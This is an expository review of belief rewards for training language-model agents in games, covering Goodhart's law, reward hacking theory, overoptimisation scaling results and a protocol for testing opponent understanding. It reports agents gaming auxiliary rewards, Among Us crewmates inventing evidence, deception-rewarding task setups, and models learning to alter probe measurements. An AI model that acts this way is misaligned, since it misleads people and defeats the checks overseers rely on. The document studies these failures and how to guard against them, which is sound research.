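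The belief model creates another loophole because D-BOS uses one network to represent how players in every role behave. An update could therefore lower the estimated suspicion of a spy by making loyal players act more like spies. In some experiments, Sane and colleagues prevented this by applying the belief gradient only to the spy's part of the policy. The estimated belief can also differ from what observers think, because they may not follow Bayes' rule or know how the agent's policy has changed.

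Agents trained without belief rewards may still receive other auxiliary rewards. Chen and colleagues' agents earn small bonuses for useful messages and, in the search tasks, for agreeing on an answer. The search tasks have no explicit penalty for wrong answers, so if agreement on a wrong answer counts, a pair could earn the agreement bonus without solving the task.

The task reward itself may also favour deception or exploitation. A spy in Avalon wins by misleading the loyal players, so a more accurate critic would make D-BOS better at deceiving them. ShapeLLM's shaper learned to exploit its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma because the game's own payoffs rewarded exploitation.

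## Why optimising a measure can separate it from understanding

In a hypothetical 50-round matching game, an agent guesses which of two moves its opponent will make each round, gaining 1 point for a right guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. The opponent repeats its previous move 80 per cent of the time, and the agent sees one move before scoring begins. The agent can earn an average of 50 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 30 points by always guessing the previous move, without modelling what the opponent believes or wants.

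Adding a reward for correct predictions wouldn't help. No strategy can predict this opponent correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, so an agent that had worked out why the opponent repeats itself would earn the same prediction and task rewards as one that followed the simple rule. Training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn, which is probably the rule.

If the opponent responds by playing randomly, the rule's accuracy drops to 50 per cent and its average payoff to 0. This doesn't show that the agent lacked understanding, because no agent can do better against random play. An opponent that switches moves 80 per cent of the time is a better test, because the rule then earns −30, while an agent that noticed the new pattern could earn close to +30.

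### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can happen at once.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measured score is the true quality plus a random error, because choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose a judge model rates how well an agent's guesses match its opponent's intentions, and that true quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed across responses, with variances of 4 and 1. On average, 4/(4 + 1) of a response's lead over the mean is real, so a response rated 5 points above the mean is about 4 points better than the mean.

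This effect is mild by itself, since a higher score still means higher quality on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, over-optimising the measure can be harmful, not just useless. This may matter for rewards that are based on log-probabilities and have no upper limit, because one badly misread belief could outweigh many real improvements.

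Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the measure worked. For example, a stand-in listener may predict reactions to ordinary Werewolf accusations quite well. If a designer trains a speaker against it for long enough, the speaker may start writing messages unlike any the stand-in was trained on, and the stand-in's predictions will become unreliable. The designer may get little warning, because the measure was reliable at every earlier stage.

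In causal Goodhart, the agent raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Players who understand their opponents usually predict them well, but a tic-tac-toe player can also improve its predictions by making threats that force the opponent's reply.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose a poker agent earns a reward for each correct prediction. Its opponent plays predictably in nine hands worth 1 chip each, then unexpectedly in a tenth worth 20. The agent predicts 90 per cent of the hands correctly but loses 11 chips overall.

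Manheim and Garrabrant also put the "cobra effect" in the adversarial group. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A belief reward can be exploited in a similar way without the model intending any deception, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward.

### When other agents are learning too

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this analysis to five failures that arise between agents.

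The first is accidental steering, in which actions that are harmless on their own cause harm together. Suppose five villagers each slightly overstate a suspicion that Yellow is the wolf, and each message doubles a listener's odds that this is true. One message raises the listener's belief from 50 to 67 per cent, and all five raise it to 97 per cent.

In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. If two crewmates saw the same murder and each is rewarded only for the change in belief after its own message, both have a reason to report it first and little reason to spend a turn on a less dramatic clue that nobody else has.

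The poker opponent used adversarial optimisation by exploiting the agent's expectations. Input spoofing means giving a learner false evidence, as when an impostor invents a sighting, and input filtering means hiding true evidence, as when an impostor keeps quiet about a sighting.

Goal co-option means taking control of another agent's reward, its data or the system it runs on. Strat-Reasoner is vulnerable to this because each player writes the answers used to score the other's guesses, though neither gains directly by falsifying those answers.

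Manheim also warns that self-play can reinforce a system's own mistakes. Suppose two copies of a model both write short messages when they have a weak hand, and both treat a short message as a sign of one. Each copy is rewarded for correctly predicting the other, even if no other player has this habit.

### When a proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Suppose a player's true score is the number of opponents it reads correctly out of Blue, Green and Grey. If the belief measure covers only Blue, a player that reads only Blue correctly ranks above one that reads only Green and Grey correctly, despite having a lower true score. If the measure covers Blue and Green, it never reverses the true ranking, as long as a player either always reads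 a given opponent correctly or never does.

But most players are right only some of the time:

| Player | Measured score (Blue and Green) | True score (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Blue in 50% of games and nobody else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads Blue in 40% of games and Grey in all of them | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The worse player now scores higher on the measure. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies can choose actions with any probability, and neither reward is constant across policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order. A task reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping meet this requirement under the conditions described earlier, but most other belief rewards do not.

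The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also requires a true reward to compare the measure with. Here that would be understanding, but nobody has a formula for it, and it involves how an agent responds to different opponents. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it.

### The angle between the measure and the goal

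In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain how training can reach a harmful policy. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, then along that boundary.

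The angle between the two directions measures how much the proxy differs from the true reward. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90 degrees, training on the proxy almost always improves both at first, but the true reward may fall later.

Suppose a model divides a limited reasoning budget between choosing its moves, *x*, and predicting its opponent, *y*. Its game score is 2*x* + *y* and its prediction score is *x* + 2*y*. The angle between these is about 37 degrees. If the model starts with 0.2 of its budget on each activity and trains only on the prediction score, it goes through these stages:

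| Stage | Share on moves | Share on prediction | Prediction score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole budget in use | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| End | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The model's prediction score and game score both rise while it has unused budget. After that, it can improve its predictions only by using less of that budget on its moves, so its game score falls.

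Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training before such a fall, which requires the designer to have an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, this threshold is 0.6 × √5 ≈ 1.34. The gain drops from 2.24 to 0.71 per unit when the budget runs out, so the rule stops training at that point, where the game score is 1.4.

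They tested the idea in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, not on language models. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The protection fails if the real angle is larger than θ. The rule also assumes that the environment and the proxy stay fixed, but in self-play the opponents change, and many belief rewards change when the model that supplies the beliefs changes.

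### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy that serves as the standard of acceptable behaviour. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than under the base policy. To prevent this, training maximises

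$$J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here *J* is the expected proxy reward and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. μ is how often a policy takes each action in each state, and χ² measures how far these frequencies are from the base policy's.

Suppose σ is 1, a new policy raises the proxy reward by 0.5, and the square root of χ² is 0.6. If *r* is 0.8, the penalty is 0.36, which leaves a net gain of 0.14 and guarantees that the true reward has improved. If *r* is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.52, which is larger than the proxy gain, so the true reward may still have improved but there is no guarantee.

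The usual KL penalty for language models compares the text two models would write in the same situation. The χ² penalty also accounts for which situations they reach. This could matter in a discussion game, where a slightly different message can lead to a very different conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual kind in four settings, including traffic control and language-model training on human preferences.

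Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method gives only weak protection in the worst case. They train the policy against the least favourable of the many true rewards that could have the same correlation with the proxy. Their method achieved better worst-case rewards in five simulated environments. Both approaches depend on a good estimate of *r*, which is hard to get when the true reward is as difficult to measure as understanding.

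### How far language models can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in GPT-3 models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised language models against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

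$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4. It returns to its starting level when the divergence reaches about 55.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty worked only like early stopping, since models at the same distance from the starting model had the same gold score with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart and thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, which may not hold for later models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula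 fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They then used each reward model to choose among as many as 8,192 responses. Their theory and measurements suggest that the best possible improvement grows roughly as

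$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of preferences and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further movement brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly, since 500 times as many preferences raise the limit by about 40 per cent. These experiments selected responses but did not train a policy, so they leave open whether reinforcement learning follows the same law.

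None of these experiments rewarded beliefs about other players. For a belief reward, the closest equivalent to *M* may be the number of labelled examples used to train a probe or judge. If so, a designer with few labels should keep the model close to its starting point. Wang's prediction rewards are more like a belief reward than the rewards in these experiments, and they raised accuracy while task success collapsed.

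Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance where a proxy will break down. The 2022 experiments suggest that such prediction is sometimes possible when a gold score is available. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to data from choosing the best of up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict how the gold score would change with up to 60,000. A designer who records only the belief reward cannot fit such a curve because they have no gold score.

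### Safeguards and their tests

If the belief reward has a small weight, the task reward takes priority when the two conflict. In the reasoning-budget example, once the model is using its whole budget, shifting effort from its moves to prediction would not increase its total reward at any weight below 1.

Large weights on the belief reward hurt both ΔBelief-RL and Strat-Reasoner, so the tests broadly support small ones. With GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cancel the benefit of a small weight.

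Fading out the extra reward should remove its direct influence by the end of training, but it can't undo habits the agent has already learned. In Wang's experiments, both slow and fast fading did worse than training without the extra reward, though those experiments rewarded predictions of the environment rather than beliefs about other players.

Early stopping needs a separate measure, because the belief reward may keep rising after play has started to get worse. The stopping measure can itself become a target, as may have happened with the search program used for Strat-Reasoner. For example, if a designer tests 20 equally good saved versions of a model and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

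Penalties for drift limit how far a policy can move into situations where the measure is unreliable. The KL penalty in the Among Us experiments preserved the models' English, but that doesn't show that it kept the belief measure accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their stronger penalty on other kinds of reward.

Varied opponents reduce the reward for some shortcuts. Suppose half the opponents in the matching game repeat their last move 80 per cent of the time and the other half switch 80 per cent of the time. Always guessing that the opponent will repeat its last move is then right half the time and earns 0 on average. An agent that identifies its opponent's habit within a few rounds can still approach 80 per cent accuracy. It might do so with a slightly longer rule, such as predicting switches instead of repeats after several misses, so varied opponents reward adaptation without guaranteeing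 deeper understanding.

*EpiAgent* combined a belief reward with several types of opponent, but the ablation described earlier tested the effect of the reward, not the variety of opponents. In Among Us, adding one frozen partner was enough to end a convention of silence.

A designer can also keep one belief measure out of training and use it as a check. If the rewarded measure keeps improving while the other doesn't, the agent may be exploiting the reward. Training on a measurement of a model's internal states can make that measurement less reliable as a check, because the model may learn to change the measurement without changing what it was meant to measure.

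*EpiAgent* used a separate measure of this kind, accuracy at naming the opponent's persona, and it is encouraging that this accuracy rose during training. A harder test would be whether the measure reveals the problem in an agent known to be exploiting its reward.

### The case for using imperfect measures

An imperfect belief reward can still be worth using, because the alternative is often to train on the task reward alone, which also measures understanding imperfectly. In the matching game, always guessing the previous move earned 30 points without any belief reward.

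The theoretical results also don't imply that every imperfect proxy will do harm. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward did not fall after its initial rise. Gold scores in the GPT-3 experiments improved before they declined, even though those models had no separate task reward to constrain them.

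Many belief rewards have two advantages over the reward models in those experiments. They add to the task reward instead of replacing it, and they rely on a known answer. A learned reward model can be wrong about which response people prefer, but the game's record of who is the werewolf is correct. With a small weight, such a reward can help an agent learn from games where winning or losing provides little feedback, as it may have done in Twenty Questions.

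A correct answer doesn't show that the agent reached it in the right way. Training on Hi-ToM's correct answers still produced an inverted difficulty curve. In Among Us, the crewmates invented evidence even though the reward used the impostor's true identity. A belief reward is therefore easier to justify when the program can check whether a belief follows from the evidence, as in Combination Lock, and not only whether it is true.

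## Testing whether a trained agent understands its opponent

A player can predict an opponent's next move correctly and still respond badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call skill at prediction "literal theory of mind" and skill at adapting to a particular opponent "functional theory of mind". They argue that most tests of language models measure only literal theory of mind, because the model answers questions about other agents instead of playing with them.

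### Prediction and play can come apart

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player loses by not responding to its opponent in the best way. Over *T* rounds, it is

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*}-r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the player's reward in round *t* and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best possible play against that opponent.

In the simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns +1 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player that always plays paper earns 1 per round. A player that chooses at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round. The third column below gives the regret each player would have had if it had followed its own predictions.

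| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of results | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move correctly but played about as badly as a random player, while the DeepSeek model played much better than it could have by acting on its own poor predictions.

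The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, so a model might not have made the prediction while it was playing. To check this, Riemer and colleagues added the prediction to the prompt for the move, and in another test they added the opponent's actual next move. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round when given the opponent's next move, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward.

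These are old models, and Riemer and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning would easily solve such simple games. But an agent that does well against a constant opponent may not adapt to others. Against an opponent playing a version of tit-for-tat, the DeepSeek model's regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91.

Newer models can also do better on questions about their partners' knowledge than on the task itself, or the reverse. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on household tasks in which agents have private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder of two task sets, GPT-5.4 completed the task in 3.3 per cent of attempts but answered the knowledge questions correctly in 44.2 per cent. However, the program that wrote this set worked mainly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard set, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both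 measures, while a Gemini Flash model completed 42.5 per cent of tasks but answered the knowledge questions correctly in only 27.5 per cent.

Asking a model to predict its opponent can improve its play even when the predictions are poor. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict the employer's choice first, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so asking for a prediction may have helped by making the model's play less repetitive.

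### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

An agent's belief about its opponent's beliefs is usually impossible to check, because nobody has a record of what the opponent believes. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using opponents whose beliefs a program calculates.

Each match has 50 rounds, and both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the opposite. A player that chooses at random averages 0 against any opponent, so a score far below 0 means the opponent is exploiting a pattern in the player's choices.

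Some opponents follow simple strategies, such as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss. Others model the agent at different depths. ToM0 estimates how often the agent makes each choice, ToM1 assumes the agent is making such estimates about it, and ToM2 reasons one level further.

Before every round, the program records two probabilities. The opponent's belief, *b*, is the probability it gives to the agent choosing 1. The opponent's action probability, *q*, is the chance that the opponent will choose 1. Suppose the agent is the seeker, the opponent is the hider, and *b* is 0.7. The opponent will favour 0, so *q* might be 0.25, and the agent's best choice is 0.

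Xie and colleagues used these probabilities in three kinds of test:

- **Live play** measures the agent's payoff while its choices affect what the opponent learns.
- **Fixed-history forecasts** ask for *q* or *b* at points in recorded matches, so every model sees the same evidence and no forecast can change what happens next.
- **Supplied information** gives the model something normally hidden, such as the opponent's type or its true belief, to find out whether the model can use it.

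### Better play without accurate beliefs

Xie and colleagues first used supervised training, with no reward, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of the best reply to the move an opponent actually made. Against ToM2, the model's average payoff as seeker was −13.5 before this training and +2.3 after it. As hider, the model went from losing 14.4 points per match to losing 1.2.

A payoff of −13.5 means winning 36.5 per cent of rounds, and +2.3 means winning 52.3 per cent. A random player's average over the 20 test matches would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the trained model was not clearly better than random. It no longer lost heavily, but a player can achieve that just by becoming harder to predict.

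A second version learned from the same matches to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own. It also played better against ToM2 after training, but its reports of the opponent's belief *b* were less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5. Over six recorded matches of ten rounds each, the reports had a mean squared error of 0.01614, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 percentage points. The constant guess would have had a mean squared error of 0.01052, or a typical error of about 10 points, because the opponents' beliefs usually stayed close to 50 per cent.

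The two results come from different trained models, since the rise from −13.5 to +2.3 is for the version that wrote only its move. Six short matches are also a small sample.

Even so, the combination is easy to explain, because in this game the best response to a forecast depends only on whether it is above or below 0.5. If *q* is 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 leads to the right choice despite a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.49 leads to the wrong one with a squared error of only 0.0036.

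### Rewarding the prediction

Xie and colleagues then continued from the second version with GRPO, using recorded matches. A response earned 0.95 for correctly predicting the opponent's move and 0.05 for its format. It could earn another 1 for choosing the right reply, but only if the prediction was correct. The table gives the average payoff per match early in training and at the end:

| Opponent | Seeker, 100 updates | Seeker, 600 updates | Hider, 100 updates | Hider, 600 updates |
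|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +29.6 | +38.3 | +25.1 | +33.4 |
| ToM2 | −1.8 | +1.0 | −2.8 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −7.3 | −17.5 |

Win-stay, lose-shift bases its next move on the last round, so an agent can beat it by learning a short rule. An untrained Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 48 in each of its 20 matches against this opponent in one of the roles. ToM2 has no such easy pattern, and the trained model only broke even with it. Both opponents appeared in the training matches, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 did not appear in training, and the trained model, playing as hider, did worse against it as training went on.

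These runs were exploratory. Xie and colleagues have no matching test from before the reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of any score came from the prediction reward. The table also covers only one training run, and another could have gone differently.

Another run rewarded the model for giving an accurate probability instead of naming the right move, with small bonuses when its prediction, preferred reply and final choice agreed. After 120 updates, the three agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. But in new matches the model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.117, worse than the 0.078 from always answering 0.5, and its average payoff was −4.4. One possible reason is that all 120 updates reused matches collected at the start, while the model's changing play led to different situations in the test.

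In a smaller run, which also rewarded accurate beliefs, the model's payoff as seeker rose from −13.7 to −4.3 during training, while its accuracy at predicting the opponent fell from 70 to 60 per cent. This is only weak evidence that play can improve while prediction gets worse, because there were just six test matches per role.

### The shuffled-belief test

An agent that does better when given its opponent's true belief may be using the content of that belief, or it may benefit just from having a number to reason about. The shuffled-belief test separates these explanations by giving the agent either the true belief or one from a different match, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. An agent that uses the content should do better with the true belief.

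GPT-5.4 clearly passed this test. Across 54 decisions, it chose the best action 66.7 per cent of the time when using its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 96.3 per cent when given the true belief. Its expected regret per round was 0.19 lower with the true belief than with its own estimate, and 0.30 lower than with a shuffled belief taken from an unrelated match. Its own estimates were therefore apparently more useful than shuffled beliefs, though less useful than the true ones.

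The result for a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning was less clear. This model came from a short run of 25 updates, not the run in the table. Switching between true and shuffled beliefs changed 62 of its 600 choices, so the supplied number affected its play. But the true beliefs reduced its forecast error by only 0.0024, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0012 to 0.0063, so they may have helped slightly or not at all. A model with only the supervised training changed 64 of its 600 choices in the same test, so the reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made play depend more on the supplied belief.

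Using a supplied belief is also easier than working one out. Given the opponent's exact update rules, GPT-5.4 calculated *q* almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. When it had only the match history, its reports of *b* had an error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 from a constant guess.

Qwen showed a similar weakness when trained directly on the true values of *q*. Its forecast error was 0.012 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Qwen was then trained further, either with the description in every example or with it left out of half. For the same amount of training, the error on prompts without the description was 0.049 in the first case and 0.034 in the second. Leaving it out improved forecasts about ToM1 and ToM2 but made those about ToM0 worse. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the better forecasts led to better play.

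### When a model doesn't use what it has

Sobotka and colleagues asked how much models' play would improve if they acted on the information in their own activations. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B without further training. In repeated games with two actions, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability. A probe estimated that probability from the model's activations, and a program calculated the best response to the estimate.

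Suppose action A earns the model 6 if the opponent also plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always earns 4. If the probe estimates a 70 per cent chance that the opponent will play A, A is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 on average and is the better choice. A model that plays each action half the time will average 4.4.

Responding optimally to the probe's estimate would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95 per cent of these games. For Llama, this would have achieved 96.2 per cent of the possible improvement over its actual play, which covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance between random and optimal play. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have improved their results, although the probes were usually more accurate.

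Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. When Sobotka and colleagues changed the order of the labels, the models still preferred A, regardless of its position. They also altered the activations to represent a different opponent strategy. The models' choices then moved in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so the activations influenced play, but unreliably.

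The 95 per cent figure applies only to the repeated two-action games, not to the poker and word games in the same work. Sobotka and colleagues also found that a simple predictor using the raw history came close to the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy. Counting the opponent's past moves would therefore have allowed similar gains. The models failed to use information available to them, but it may have been closer to a tally of the opponent's moves than to a model of the opponent.

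The gap between stated beliefs and play may be smaller in more capable models. With GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in two-action games but reopened in three-action games.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a maze with no opponent. In three of the failures they examined, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to move into it.

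### A test protocol

Llama 2 had a good belief score in rock-paper-scissors but did not act on its beliefs, and the DeepSeek model played well despite a poor belief score. A test of understanding therefore has to measure beliefs, play and the connection between them. The following protocol combines methods from these studies, and each part rules out a different explanation for a good result.

Testing against **held-out opponents** rules out memorisation of the agent's training partners. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that agents trained against fixed expert opponents did worse in unfamiliar games than agents trained by self-play, so a high score against familiar opponents can be misleading. *MINDGAMES* offers a fixed set of opponents that a designer can reserve for testing. These opponents have low error rates, which matters because some agents in the competition's Secret Mafia game owed their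 high rankings partly to other players' invalid moves.

**Opponents that change strategy** can be used to detect an agent that sticks to its first impression. For example, an opponent that repeats its last move 80 per cent of the time might, halfway through a match, start switching moves 80 per cent of the time. The test should measure how many rounds the agent takes to recover its payoff. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it measures how often the agent cooperates. Payoff is a better measure, because an agent that starts cooperating again with an opponent that now always defects has not adapted.

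The change should sometimes come late in the game, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models' beliefs responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10 of their repeated games, the agreement between the probed belief updates and the correct Bayesian updates had fallen to less than half its initial level. An agent might therefore notice a change in round 5 but miss the same change in round 40.

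Testing the agent's forecasts on fixed histories prevents it from scoring well by steering its opponents into predictable positions. The agent should give probabilities instead of the single best guess that Strat-Reasoner requires, because that guess can be the same whether an opponent bluffs rarely or often.

Recorded matches can't show whether an agent understands how its own moves affect an opponent, because the moves weren't chosen at random. For example, negotiators may concede when they already expect a deal, so concessions can precede agreement without causing it. Jiang and Wang propose recording a forecast of the other person's reply to each of two messages, then choosing at random which message to send. The forecast should beat one predictor that uses only the conversation and another that uses only each message's average success rate. None of the 25 works on language models they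 checked had tested forecasts of real people's responses to moves chosen by the system or experimenter. If the opponent is a program, a tester can also replay the same position with each move.

**Simple-rule baselines** test whether surface patterns alone could explain the agent's success. At a minimum, the agent should beat a constant guess, a prediction based on the frequency of the opponent's past moves, and a rule that uses only the last round. Designers can also search for less obvious rules, as Zhong and colleagues did when they found shortcuts in belief questions. High scores on such questions had often failed to transfer to new datasets.

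The test should include situations in which these rules and a model of the opponent's beliefs lead to different predictions. Suppose two opponents have each chosen 1 in six of the last ten rounds. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, and the other responds to the agent's habits. If the agent has just changed its habits, only the second opponent's next move should change. A rule that counts past moves can't be right about both opponents, because it gives the same forecast for each.

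Training a small predictor on the same histories shows whether accurate forecasts were possible. In hide-and-seek, such a predictor had an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The histories therefore contained useful information that GPT-5.4 missed, although the predictor had the advantage of training on this game.

Testing an agent with both **true and shuffled beliefs** rules out one whose stated belief has no effect on its choices, and one that reacts to a belief without using its content. *EpiAgent* shows that testers can replace beliefs during live play and see the effect on payoff. The test also needs repeated runs with the belief unchanged, because a language model may choose differently when given the same prompt again. *TriEx* (2026) uses this control and changes only the numbers that describe the agent's beliefs about other players. If 8 per cent of decisions change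 on a rerun and 10 per cent change with a different belief, the belief has made little difference.

Shuffled beliefs should come from similar positions, because a belief that makes no sense in the current match could confuse the agent and make the true belief look more useful than it is.

**A measure never used as a reward** helps rule out the possibility that the agent has only learned to satisfy the scorer. If training rewarded written predictions graded by a judge model, the test could instead score the agent's probabilities against the opponent's actual moves, or use a probe, which is a predictor trained on the model's internal activations. A probe needs its own baseline, such as a similar predictor that sees only the raw history, to check that its accuracy depends on something the model worked out. Designers should also not use the measure to decide when to stop training or which version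 to keep.

All these tests should compare the trained agent with the model it started from and with an agent that received the same training without the belief reward. Otherwise, a good result might come from abilities the model already had or from the extra practice. Repeating the training several times, both with and without the belief reward, would show whether the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

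A designer can also use the pattern of results to decide what to fix. If an agent plays well with the true belief but poorly with its own, as GPT-5.4 did in hide-and-seek, it needs to get better at inferring beliefs from play. If it plays badly even with a correct prediction of the opponent's next move, as Llama 3 did in rock-paper-scissors, it needs to get better at choosing a response, and more reward for accurate predictions is unlikely to help.
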